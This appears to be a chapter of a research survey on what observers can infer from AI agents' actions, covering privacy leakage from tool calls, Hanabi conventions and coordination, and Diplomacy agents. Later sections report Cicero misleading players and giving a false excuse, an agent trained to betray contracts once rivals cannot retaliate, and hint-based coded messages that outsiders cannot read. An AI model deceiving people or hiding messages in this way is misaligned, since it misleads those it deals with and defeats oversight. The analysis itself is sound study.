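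In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out 4,000 tasks for 1,000 invented users, in areas such as travel and health. They then gave other language models a record of the agents' tool calls (requests to outside services such as maps), but not the conversations with the users. The models guessed 26.25% of the users' personal attributes correctly, compared with 17.97% when they had no record. Linking the records of a user's four tasks raised the figure to 32.77%. The hidden facts concerned the user, but the same method would work for facts about the agent. The baseline is important because guessing alone could account for more than two thirds of the 26.25%.

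Most of the useful evidence was in the content of the requests and the results, and the bare pattern of an agent's behaviour may reveal much less. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) describes a test on 244 pairs of runs that differed only in a private fact, which the agents never disclosed. A classifier given only structural features of the runs was used to tell the members of each pair apart. It was right 50.2% of the time at the shortest time horizon and 50.0% at the longest, no better than chance. At the middle horizon it was right 56.6% of the time, far more than chance would explain, but the researchers traced this to how they had built the dataset, which they might otherwise have mistaken for a real signal.

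### Reading an agent's internal state

If the observer is a neural network, researchers can also look inside it for signs of listening. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, the 2018 study of agents spreading out over landmarks, used a linear decoder, which makes predictions from a weighted sum of its inputs. Given one agent's internal activity, the decoder predicted with 50–70% accuracy which of three landmarks another agent would end up at, where chance would give 33%. It was more accurate when given activity from the network's first hidden layer than when given the agent's raw observations, so the network had made the information easier to extract.

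With the standard training method, agents developed favourite landmarks, and in one run an agent ended up at the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes. A decoder could therefore score well by always naming the favourite. To rule out this trivial explanation, the researchers took their main results from agents whose order they had shuffled in every episode.

Another simple explanation could account for part of the result. If the agents end up at different landmarks, an agent's own destination rules out one of the three for the others, so a decoder that detected only that destination would guess another agent's correctly about half the time. The researchers also did not alter the hidden activity to see whether the agent would move differently, so they did not show that the agent used the information.

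*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) shows that a model can have information and still often fail to use it. The test messages came from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse, who wanted either recognition or criticism. A decoder identified which they wanted from a small language model's internal state with 100% accuracy. Yet when people wanted recognition, the model responded accordingly only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Kwon first tried altering the internal state in the layer where decoding worked best, which failed. A different method, applied in a later layer, raised the figure to 98%. The decoder worked perfectly on all six models in the main comparison, and three of them showed a clear gap between what could be decoded and how the model responded.

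Kwon's result also shows a limit of behavioural tests. An observer may draw a conclusion from an action without acting on it, so a researcher who looks only at behaviour could miss a signal that changed what the observer represents.

### Measuring a misreading

Positive listening shows that an observer reacted to an action, but not whether she read it correctly. As an illustration, one could measure the misreading of an action a as

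M(a) = |q(a) − p(a)|

where q(a) is the probability of hostility that the observer infers from the action, and p(a) is the probability she would have reached from the same prior if she had known how often each type of agent really takes it. In the file example, she inferred 0.4 from the lock when the correct answer was 0.1, so the misreading was 0.3. After the second lock it was 0.7.

The measure also covers signals that an observer misses. In the example with two equally likely types, an observer who ignores the action stays at 0.5 when she should be at 0.9 or 0.1, so her misreading is 0.4. Averaging the misreading over an agent's actions, weighted by how often it takes each one, gives a score for its whole policy. If both types lock the file 60% of the time, which the colleague misreads by 0.3, and otherwise convert a copy, which the colleague misreads by about 0.05, the average is 0.6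 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2.

Finding q means learning what the observer believes. A researcher can ask a person, though the question may make her think of hostility when she hadn't before. For language models, *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) proposes a two-stage test in which the model first suggests intentions that might explain some behaviour, then works out which of them the evidence supports.

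Finding p is harder. A researcher can run a benign agent a thousand times and count the locks, but also needs hostile agents for comparison, and may have to build them or guess how they would act. It may even be unclear whether a language model is benign or hostile. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that we can infer what someone believes from their actions if we know what they want, but that a language model's beliefs and wants are often both uncertain. The measure is therefore most useful where the researcher has set the agent's goal, as in a game or a simulation.

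## What happens when agents turn ordinary actions into a code?

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can communicate only through their moves, so researchers use it to study how actions acquire meanings. Two to five players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card returns a token, and the team loses one of its three lives if someone plays a card that isn't next in its pile. Each card on a pile scores a point, up to a maximum of 25. Under the strict rules, a team that runs out of lives scores zero, but some researchers let it keep its points.

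Suppose Alice tells Bob that his newest card is red. He would learn its colour even if she chose hints at random. But hints are limited, so he can also ask why she chose that one. If they only name the colour of cards that can be played, he should play it. This second meaning depends on a convention, a shared habit that gives an action a meaning it would not have by itself. Alice and Bob want the same score, so he has no reason to suspect her of hostility. He is trying to infer what she can see in his hand.

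### A belief that every player can calculate

To interpret the hint, Bob needs to know what Alice believes, which partly depends on what she thinks he believes, and so on. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) avoided this regress by having all players track a public belief, which gives the probability of each hidden card based only on what everyone can see. The players all apply the same formula to the same information, so they get the same probabilities.

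At the start of Alice's turn, a neural network takes the public belief and chooses a rule for her, such as "hint red if Bob's newest card is playable, and otherwise discard". The network has no access to Bob's cards, so the rule has to cover every hand that Alice might be looking at. Bob knows the rule too, because he runs the same network with the same random seed. Alice then looks at his hand and does what the rule prescribes. Finally, both players update the public belief:

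new P(hand) ∝ old P(hand) if the rule prescribes the observed action for that hand, and 0 otherwise.

If Alice discards, Bob now knows that his newest card is not playable, even though her move had nothing to do with his cards.

Two players can start with any of 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands, so Foerster and colleagues had to approximate. They kept a separate probability for each card and estimated the updates from thousands of sampled hands.

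Their agents averaged 24.174 points in two-player games, or 23.917 under the strict rules, about 9 points more than earlier learning agents. Roughly 40% of the information they exchanged came from conventions. For example, when one agent hinted red or yellow, the other played its newest card next more than 80% of the time. The agents also sometimes gave up a life to tell a teammate something by trying to play a card that didn't fit, which a person watching would probably take for a blunder.

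### Why exploration blurs the code

A code depends on players following it, and random exploration makes their actions less informative. How much information is lost depends on what the observer already believed. Suppose Alice's convention is to hint red exactly when Bob's newest card is playable, but 10% of the time she picks one of her 20 possible actions at random. She then hints red with probability 0.905 if the card is playable and 0.005 if it isn't. If Bob thought the chance of a playable card was 20%, her hint raises it to 98%. If he thought it was 1%, her hint raises it to only 65%. Exploration therefore does the most damage to messages that the observer finds surprising. If Alice always acted at random, her hint would not change Bob's belief at all.

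The Bayesian Action Decoder avoids this problem by experimenting with rules instead of single actions, and every agent knows which rule is being tried, even if it is an odd one. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces a simpler method, SAD, in which each agent chooses two actions during training: the one it rates best and one that may be random. Only the second is played, but teammates see both, so they can learn what the agent would have done without exploring. After training, the agents stop exploring and the two actions are the same.

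Under the strict rules, the best SAD agents scored 24.08 in two-player games, compared with 23.92 for the earlier method. The second action contributed little to this, as agents averaged 23.87 with it and 23.83 without it across 13 training runs. It helped more in five-player games, where the averages were 22.06 and 21.18, but made no significant difference with three players. Using the second action requires access to what a teammate would have done, which an observer of a deployed agent doesn't have.

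### Hints as a message channel

Both methods let agents discover a code by trial and error. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead provided one. They used what they call scouting actions, which mainly change what players can observe and all have the same effect on the rest of the game, or none. Hanabi hints qualify because each one uses a single token. In the simplest version, a random table assigns a message to each hint before training, and the agents learn when to send a message and which one to send.

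In a more elaborate version, a player uses one hint to send different messages to several teammates. Suppose Alice wants to send the number 3 to Bob, 6 to Carol and 2 to Dan. The numbers run from 0 to 7, and each follows from the recipient's cards by a rule that everyone knows. Alice adds the three numbers to get 11, subtracts 8 and gives the hint that stands for 3. Bob can see the other two hands, so he knows Carol's number is 6 and Dan's is 2. He subtracts these from 3 to get −5, then adds 8 to get his own number, 3. Carol and Dan work out their own numbers in the same way.

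The best agents trained this way averaged 24.91 points in four-player Hanabi, compared with 23.81 for SAD. The researchers then shuffled which hint carried which message and let the agents adjust how they acted. Some of the shuffled codes did better than the original, which suggests that the literal content of the hints still mattered a little. Otherwise the assignment was arbitrary, so someone without the table would learn which of Bob's cards were red but miss the coded message.

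### Partners who learned another code

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when agents don't share a code. It used cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. Twelve SAD agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with each other. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as "play your second card". Each agent was following the code it had learned with its training partner, so the hint sent a message the first agent did not intend.

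Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with an unfamiliar partner without practice or prior agreement. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the other pays 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 every time. Strangers who each choose among the nine at random match one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would do better to choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can both single out.

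Other-Play trains agents to find such choices. If J is the team's score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, it maximises

the average over all φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

In Hanabi, the relabellings swap colours. One agent's red may be its partner's blue, so the pair cannot learn that red means "play your newest card". Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a version of SAD that also learned to predict which cards were playable, and the cross-play score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. The agents' scores with their own partners barely fell.

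They also ran a small trial in which 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and ran out of lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and ran out of lives in 85% of games. These averages include points from games in which the team ran out of lives. The result is encouraging, but the players were not experts and each played with only one agent of each kind.

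Other-Play requires designers to list the game's symmetries in advance, and it blocks only conventions that depend on breaking those symmetries. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which Other-Play doesn't block because the convention works however the colours are relabelled. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that several incompatible policies can be equally good by Other-Play's measure, and that the method doesn't reliably pick the same one each time. They proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as formally stated. But an arbitrary tie-breaker is itself a kind of convention, so they concluded that the formal statement had failed to capture the aim of zero-shot coordination.

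### Ignoring what a partner might mean

A year later, *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) took a different approach. An off-belief agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed policy, usually one that picks moves at random, but assumes that both players will act sensibly from now on. A random player is no more likely to hint red when a card is playable than when it is not, so the agent learns only which cards are red. Hu and colleagues call this kind of information grounded.

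Hu and colleagues give the example of a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal. She can also quit for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5. Agents trained in self-play use the light, but some use it to mean "cat" and others to mean "dog". When the researchers paired agents from different runs, about half the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

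Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5 with every partner. This result depends on what they assume about Bob's future play. If they also expected him to guess at random, showing him the animal would gain them nothing, and they would quit.

In theory, the method has only one solution for a given starting policy, so separately trained agents should learn the same policy. It can also reintroduce conventions gradually, in levels. A level 1 agent tends to share useful facts. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them, and a level 3 agent interprets them as if a level 2 agent had. The table gives two-player Hanabi scores from Hu and colleagues' 2021 comparison, including games with a bot trained to imitate people.

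| Method | With its own training partner | With separately trained agents | With the human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

In Hanabi, Level 1 agents do without conventions and score about 3 points less with their usual partners, which is roughly what conventions add. In the animal game, they give up half of the 10 points that a shared code would earn. These agents also don't adapt. As Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, an off-belief agent that treats past actions as random discards any convention its partner tries to establish during play. If Alice turned on the light for a cat a hundred times in a row, Bob would still ignore the light.

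### Signals that need no code

A partner's position can be informative without any convention, because a pursuer on the left blocks the left. Grupen and colleagues studied this in a game where three pursuers chase a faster evader and cannot send messages. Pursuers that move randomly almost never catch the evader, so they have almost no reward to learn from. The researchers therefore started the pursuers at 1.2 times the evader's speed and gradually slowed them down. Early in training, they also had each pursuer run straight at the evader so that it would gain experience of catching it.

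The trained pursuers could catch an evader that moved twice as fast as they did. Pursuers trained the same way but unable to see their teammates settled into fixed roles, each approaching from its own side, and failed even at 80% of the evader's speed. Seeing their teammates evidently let the first group adjust their approach.

Grupen and colleagues also measured the mutual information between one pursuer's move and a teammate's next move. It reached 0.375 bits per step for their pursuers and at most 0.15 for the other strategies. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the blind pursuers, because two pursuers can move in related ways just by following the same evader. The measure rose slightly at low speeds even for pursuers that ignored each other, which the researchers called "phantom coordination".

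### Language models and unfamiliar partners

Language models start such games knowing human habits, including written Hanabi conventions. In early 2025, *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* described large language models as still far from solving the game by themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 models and found that extra training on Hanabi data could make a small model perform as well as strong proprietary ones.

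Two models familiar with human habits may still disagree about what a signal means. Hayler and colleagues gave models the game with the cat and the dog. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat after noting that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 decided that the natural convention was for the light to mean "dog". When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the barrier about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. Apparently it expected a copy to find the same convention natural, but its own view of what was natural was inconsistent. In a small version of Hanabi, most failures likewise came from one player assuming a convention that the other wasn't following.

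Hayler and colleagues also added a short set of principles to each model's instructions, telling it to avoid actions that depend on an arbitrary convention. GPT-5.2 then failed less often in five of nine games, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in six. The principles had the same drawback as off-belief learning, since models kept choosing the safe option even in games that gave them time to establish a convention.

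In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results with newer models and a different set-up. They gave each model two hours to write a program that would play with unfamiliar partners. The model could test its program only against a copy of itself and never saw the programs from other runs. In one kitchen of a new version of Overcooked, where partners must form a convention as they play, programs from separate runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 218 points together. The best earlier method scored 23. Programs written by different models also worked well together.

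In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used two kinds of human-like partner. The first was a set of bots from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which learned from more than 100,000 human games. The second was a bot that follows the H-group conventions, a written system that many human players use. The table gives average scores for two players.

| Agent | With separately produced agents | With bots trained on human games | With the H-group bot |
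|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Fable 5.1, H-group conventions supplied | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The agents in the first row understood each other almost perfectly across training runs but did badly with both kinds of human-like partner, which shows the limits of cross-play as a test. Giving Fable the H-group conventions raised its score by more than 5 points with the bot that follows them, but not with the bots trained on human games.

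The hybrid is a neural network that learns through self-play while a penalty keeps it close to a program written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the H-group conventions. It scored higher with the H-group bot than the 21.05 that bot scores with a copy of itself. So agents no longer have to choose between a high score with agents like themselves and a code that others can read, at least when someone has written the code down.

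It is less clear how well models coordinate when they choose each action as they go, as an agent working in an office often does. Hayler and colleagues found that newer or more capable models were not reliably better at this. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2. Chirra and colleagues' models could revise and retest their programs, which seems to have been essential for consistent results. The models may also have coordinated partly because they had learned from similar text, but GPT-6 Astra did well in the six standard kitchens even though it could not name any of them.

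The models' instructions also mattered. Chirra and colleagues asked some models to write programs that would score as high as possible when paired with a copy of themselves, rather than with strangers. The more capable models scored higher on this task, but their programs also lost more points when paired with programs from other runs.

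## What do Diplomacy players read into an AI's moves and messages?

Hanabi players all want the same score, so a misread hint is only a mistake, but players of the board game Diplomacy have reasons both to help and to mislead each other. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of them supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. Usually nobody does, and the players share the points according to how many centres they hold.

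Each turn, all players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit's attack or defence. Fleets can also carry armies across the sea. An attack usually fails if both sides have equal support, so players rarely make progress alone. They can support each other's units, and much of the game is working out who will support whom.

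In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, but their promises aren't binding. In the silent version, called no-press or gunboat Diplomacy, they can communicate only through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes some of the habits players have developed. They declare war by placing units in an offensive position, and propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit. Some versions of the game also accept impossible orders. Russia might order its army in St Petersburg to support a move from Paris to London, even though the army cannot reach London, to suggest that France attack England. That order serves only as a message, while a real support uses up a unit's turn.

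Paquette and colleagues also trained a neural network called DipNet on more than 150,000 games to predict people's orders. For the 16th unit in its sequence, DipNet predicted support orders with 32.2% accuracy when it was given the previous turn's orders as well as the board, and 25.9% when it was given only the board. So past orders add some information about who will support whom beyond the position of the units. This is only weak evidence that players read each other's moves, because the past orders included each player's own.

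### Learning with and without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA through self-play, with no human data. It beat top human players in a two-player variant, with an average score of 87%. In the seven-player game, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games, scored 11.0%, where an equal share would be 14.3%. But one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%.

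DORA's habits differed from people's, and they also differed between training runs. Two DORAs from separate runs scored 7.5% and 3.2% when each played alone among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues give a likely reason, which resembles what happened in Hanabi. Two allies may do equally well whichever one attacks and whichever one supports, but a support order works only if it exactly matches the ally's move.

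DORA later played 50 games against people and averaged 13%. Three expert players reviewed some of these games without knowing which agent had played. One thought DORA made fairly good offers of support but did not seem to understand vindictiveness. In a game as Turkey, for example, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another expert said it attacked too many people at once without considering that they would turn against it. The experts inferred DORA's expectations from its moves, so their comments are evidence of how it came across more than of how it worked.

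For their next agent, Diplodocus, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added a penalty for departing from human play. They first trained a network to imitate people. During self-play, each player then maximised

u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's policy, u(π) is its expected score given what the others do, and τ is the imitation policy. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Once the calculation has settled, the player chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

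τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score from that action.

Suppose human players in a certain position support their neighbour 90% of the time and attack him 10%, and that attacking would raise the expected score by 2 percentage points. With λ at 0.1, the AI attacks 12% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it attacks 45% of the time, and with λ at 0.0001, it almost always attacks.

When Diplodocus predicted how a turn would go, it treated every player, including itself, as a random draw from a population with λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1 on most turns. It then chose its own orders with λ at 0.0001, except on the first turn. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that it did this because the other players don't know the agent's type. In effect, Diplodocus assumed that others would expect it to play much more like a person than it did.

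The agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game included one agent, and the people didn't know which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26% and ranked first and third among those who played at least five games. The margins of error were too wide to show that either version was better than the best people, but both clearly did better than DORA.

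The tournament also included BRBot, which had learned to play against an imitation of people and averaged 23%. One expert noticed that BRBot kept signalling to every other power that it wanted to work together. An offer made to everyone doesn't help anyone predict whose side the player will take. BRBot still attacked when it got the chance, so the expert thought its offers looked a little duplicitous.

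### Signal, by-product or trap?

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' stories of AI systems that surprised them. Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop a later agent, describes a silent game in which he played Austria and the AI agent Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players of the silent game often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which cannot move inland, and repeatedly ordered its units to support his in holding their positions. These supports had no tactical purpose, and Zijlstra took them to mean that Diplodocus wanted to work with him. He began to cooperate and left himself slightly open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

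The supports may have been a by-product of training on human games. If several orders are equally good, the formula above makes the agent choose each one as often as people do, whatever the value of λ. People use idle units to make friendly gestures, so Diplodocus could have copied the gesture without any goal. However, λ was so small that the orders would have to be almost exactly equal in value for this to happen. Even a small estimated benefit from Zijlstra's goodwill would have outweighed the human habit.

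Diplodocus could have learned to estimate such a benefit. It searched only one turn ahead and used a second network to estimate how well each resulting position would turn out. DipNet's inputs included the previous turn's orders, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that most later agents used a similar design. If the second network also received those orders, it could have learned that a player tends to do better after supporting a neighbour. Diplodocus would then have supported neighbours because of how they react, even if it did not represent their beliefs.

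Diplodocus's support for Zijlstra was a trap only if it was meant to make him lower his guard so that Diplodocus could attack him. This is hard to establish because a neighbour's trust is valuable both when he helps and when he leaves himself open to attack, and a network that estimates only the final score need not separate the two. One tournament expert thought that one version of Diplodocus reconsidered its alliances every turn. If so, it may have started to favour an attack only when Zijlstra left the gap.

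Researchers could test these explanations by replaying the position with Austria changed. If Diplodocus still supported an Austria that was certain to stay on guard and never cooperate, winning Zijlstra's trust was not the reason. Researchers could then make Austria willing to cooperate but never profitable for Italy to attack. If Diplodocus still supported it, the support did not depend on the prospect of an attack, and if it stopped, the trap would look more likely. This is Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention, though changing Austria may change other things too. Researchers could also count how often Diplodocus attacked players it had recently supported, since Zijlstra was describing one memorable game.

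Of the three explanations, a learned signal seems the most plausible because it fits both the tiny λ and the one-turn search. A plan to betray Zijlstra from the start seems the least plausible, though a network that gives high scores to positions with unguarded neighbours could produce much the same result without such a plan.

Zijlstra's other example ended better for the players who read the signal. When Diplodocus played Germany, it often built mainly fleets early in the game and concentrated on Scandinavia. This left its western border weak and gave France a chance to attack. Most French players did not, because they thought a Germany with so many fleets was no threat. A Germany that planned to invade France would have wanted armies, so the fleets worked as a costly signal whether or not Diplodocus meant to reassure anyone.

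### How Cicero turned plans into messages

Meta also built an agent called Cicero for the full game, which includes negotiation. In 2022 it played 40 online games against 82 people, with an average score of 25.8% compared with 12.4% for its opponents. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain how it worked in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. A planning program used the board and Cicero's conversations with the other players to predict what they would do, then picked Cicero's orders. Before Cicero wrote to a player, the program also picked the orders for that player that would help Cicero most, among those the player was likely to accept. A language model then wrote a message to fit both sets of orders, which the designers together called the "intent".

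To teach the language model this link, the designers had to label millions of human messages with the orders their senders had in mind. People's actual orders were a poor guide, because Diplomacy players lie. Before training the program that did the labelling, the designers removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). They judged dishonesty partly by how likely the other player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

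Cicero then filtered its messages. One filter used a program that predicted orders from conversations, and blocked a message if sending it would lower the probability the program gave to Cicero's planned orders. In a test, the filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but also blocked 24% of the others.

Another filter targeted messages that gave too much away. Cicero generated eight possible messages, predicted how the recipient would act after each one, and calculated its own expected score from carrying out its plan. If the scores differed enough, it discarded the three lowest-scoring messages. This filter was a simple reader model, but it predicted only what people would do in the current turn, not what they would believe. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over a whole game.

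### When a plan sounds like a promise

Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message, and carried out the latest version at the end of the turn. Suppose Cicero is playing England and tells Germany that it will support a German move into Sweden. A message from France then makes a French attack seem likely, so Cicero keeps the supporting unit at home and Germany's move fails. Cicero's message accurately described its plan at the time, but Germany took it as a commitment and now thinks England betrayed it.

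Cicero's earlier words did have some influence on its final choice. It picked the action a that maximised

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u(a) is the expected score, λ is 0.003, and τ(a) is the estimated probability that a person who had held the same conversations would take that action. Suppose such a person would keep the agreement 90% of the time and attack the partner 1% of the time. The difference between the two penalties is 0.003 × log(90), or about 0.0135. Cicero would therefore attack if that raised its expected score by more than about 1.4 percentage points, when the average score in a game is 14.3%. Its word counted for something, but a partner who relied on it as a promise would be relying on very little.

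Cicero's silences could also be informative. According to Zijlstra, when it planned to attack another player or do something else they would dislike, it would produce honest messages about its plan, reject them all as strategically harmful, and send nothing. In the published description, however, the filter for harmful messages discarded only three out of eight, so other filters or the program that decided when to write presumably contributed to the silences.

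After the first two years of the game, Cicero tried to message any player it initially planned to cooperate with, for example by supporting that player's unit or attacking the same opponent. It had no rule to message players it planned to attack, which made its silence more revealing.

To see what a player could learn from this, suppose that Cicero stays silent with 10% of the players it plans to leave alone or help and 70% of those it plans to attack. A player who initially puts the chance of an attack at 20% should raise it to

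(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 64%

on hearing nothing. With only five minutes to negotiate, though, a player might easily assume that Cicero was busy.

Cicero sometimes encouraged that assumption. Zijlstra recalls that after ignoring an ally and making an unwelcome move, it often opened the next turn with an apology such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Players often accepted this and kept working with it, as long as it did not keep giving them the same excuse. Zijlstra thinks it learned the phrase from people, who often say such things after a silence. The excuse was false if, as he describes, Cicero had processed the message and rejected its own replies. The filter for contradictions was unlikely to catch it, because it compared messages with planned orders, and the apology was about the past.

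### Was Cicero deceptive?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful", and Meta says that Cicero told other players its plans. Zijlstra explains that this was strategic, because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust you later.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) rejected this description in *AI deception*, a survey of deception by AI systems. Their main example is a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack in the North Sea. Cicero then told England it would help defend the area, and afterwards told Germany they could go ahead. Park and colleagues argue that a change of plan cannot explain this, because Cicero offered England help after agreeing to the attack.

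This is a good argument against the innocent explanation, and Cicero's design suggests how such a thing could happen. An intent was a list of orders, so Cicero had little against which to check a promise to help if somebody invaded. The filter for harmful messages may have made matters worse, because it favoured messages after which the recipient's likely moves suited Cicero's plan. If the plan was an attack, those would include messages that left the victim unprepared.

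It is harder to say whether Cicero intended to mislead England. If it kept the message because England would then leave the North Sea unguarded, it did intend to, at least by Ward and colleagues' definition. If the language model was only writing the kind of friendly message that people playing France send to England, the effect was a by-product. A record of the rejected messages and their scores would help to settle this. Cicero's designers were mostly concerned with whether each message matched the current plan, while Park and colleagues were concerned with what a partner was led to believe over several messages. Cicero could send messages that each matched its plan at the time and still mislead its partner over the whole exchange.

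In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how Cicero behaved in 24 games with people, totaling more than 200 player-hours. They asked players to mark messages they thought were lies and to guess which opponents were AI systems. They also trained a program to extract the moves a message proposed or promised. They counted a commitment as broken if a player promised a move and did not order it, even if the player had changed plans for an innocent reason and failed to mention it. The researchers argue that an innocent broken commitment still alters what the other player believes and does.

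Cicero won nearly every game, but people could reliably tell that it was an AI. It was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. Park and colleagues' example shows that Cicero could badly mislead someone, but this study suggests that it did so less than people do in a game where lying is normal.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had seven Ciceros play each other in 180 games, with three of them able to communicate. The best form of communication gained a player an average of 0.2 supply centres, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Playing as France rather than Russia gained a player 2.8. Cicero's success therefore seems to have come mainly from its tactics. The result is weaker evidence about how people responded to its messages, because all the recipients were copies of Cicero.

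General-purpose language models have been less reliable, breaking 60 to 78% of their promises to support or attack in tests from 2025. The high rate alone doesn't show that the models were lying, because a model may also change its plan or write an order that doesn't match what it meant to do.

Such promises can still carry information. Suppose a model keeps 30% of its promises to support a particular move, and gives the same support only 5% of the time when it has promised nothing. Support is then six times as likely after a promise. But a player who treats the promised support as certain overestimates its likelihood by 70 percentage points, and will probably conclude that the model is treacherous when the support doesn't come.

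### Punishing broken agreements

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when agents respond to broken promises. Their agents negotiated through contracts rather than ordinary language. Each contract restricted what both sides could do on the next turn, for example by ruling out attacks on each other. When the contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not communicate.

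The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. The simplest of these agreed to a contract and then chose its orders as if the contract did not exist. It did not try to exploit its partner's trust, yet it won significantly more often than agents that kept their word. A more sophisticated version assumed that its partner would keep the contract and looked for the best response. It won two to three times as often. In both cases, the partner would see the agent accept a contract and then make a move the contract forbade.

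Kramár and colleagues tried two defences against agents that broke contracts. In the first, an agent stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with it. In the second, it also tried to maximise its own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's, so it would accept a lower chance of winning if the offender's fell by more. When most players used this second defence, agents that freely broke contracts won less often than those that punished them.

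The punishment lasted for the rest of the game and depended only on whether the other agent had broken the contract. An agent that truthfully reported its plan and then changed it, as Cicero could, would receive the same punishment as one that had planned a betrayal. Agents in these experiments knew exactly what they had agreed to, but an agent that had to infer agreements from ordinary messages could punish others for breaking promises they never thought they had made.

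The researchers also optimised an agent to choose when to start breaking contracts against six opponents that would punish it. It learned to wait until it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate effectively. With the simple peace contracts, it kept 99.8% of its agreements and broke the rest on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53.1% of the games in which it broke an agreement, but overall it won only 1.7% more often than its opponents.

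A good record is therefore weak evidence that such an agent can be trusted. Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner is one of these careful betrayers and an 80% chance that it always keeps its word. If each agreement were an independent test, seeing the partner keep 50 of them would lower the 20% only to about 18%. The player would learn more by checking what the partner could gain from an attack and whether anyone would still be strong enough to retaliate.

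## What do an agent's offers and prices reveal, and when do they bind?

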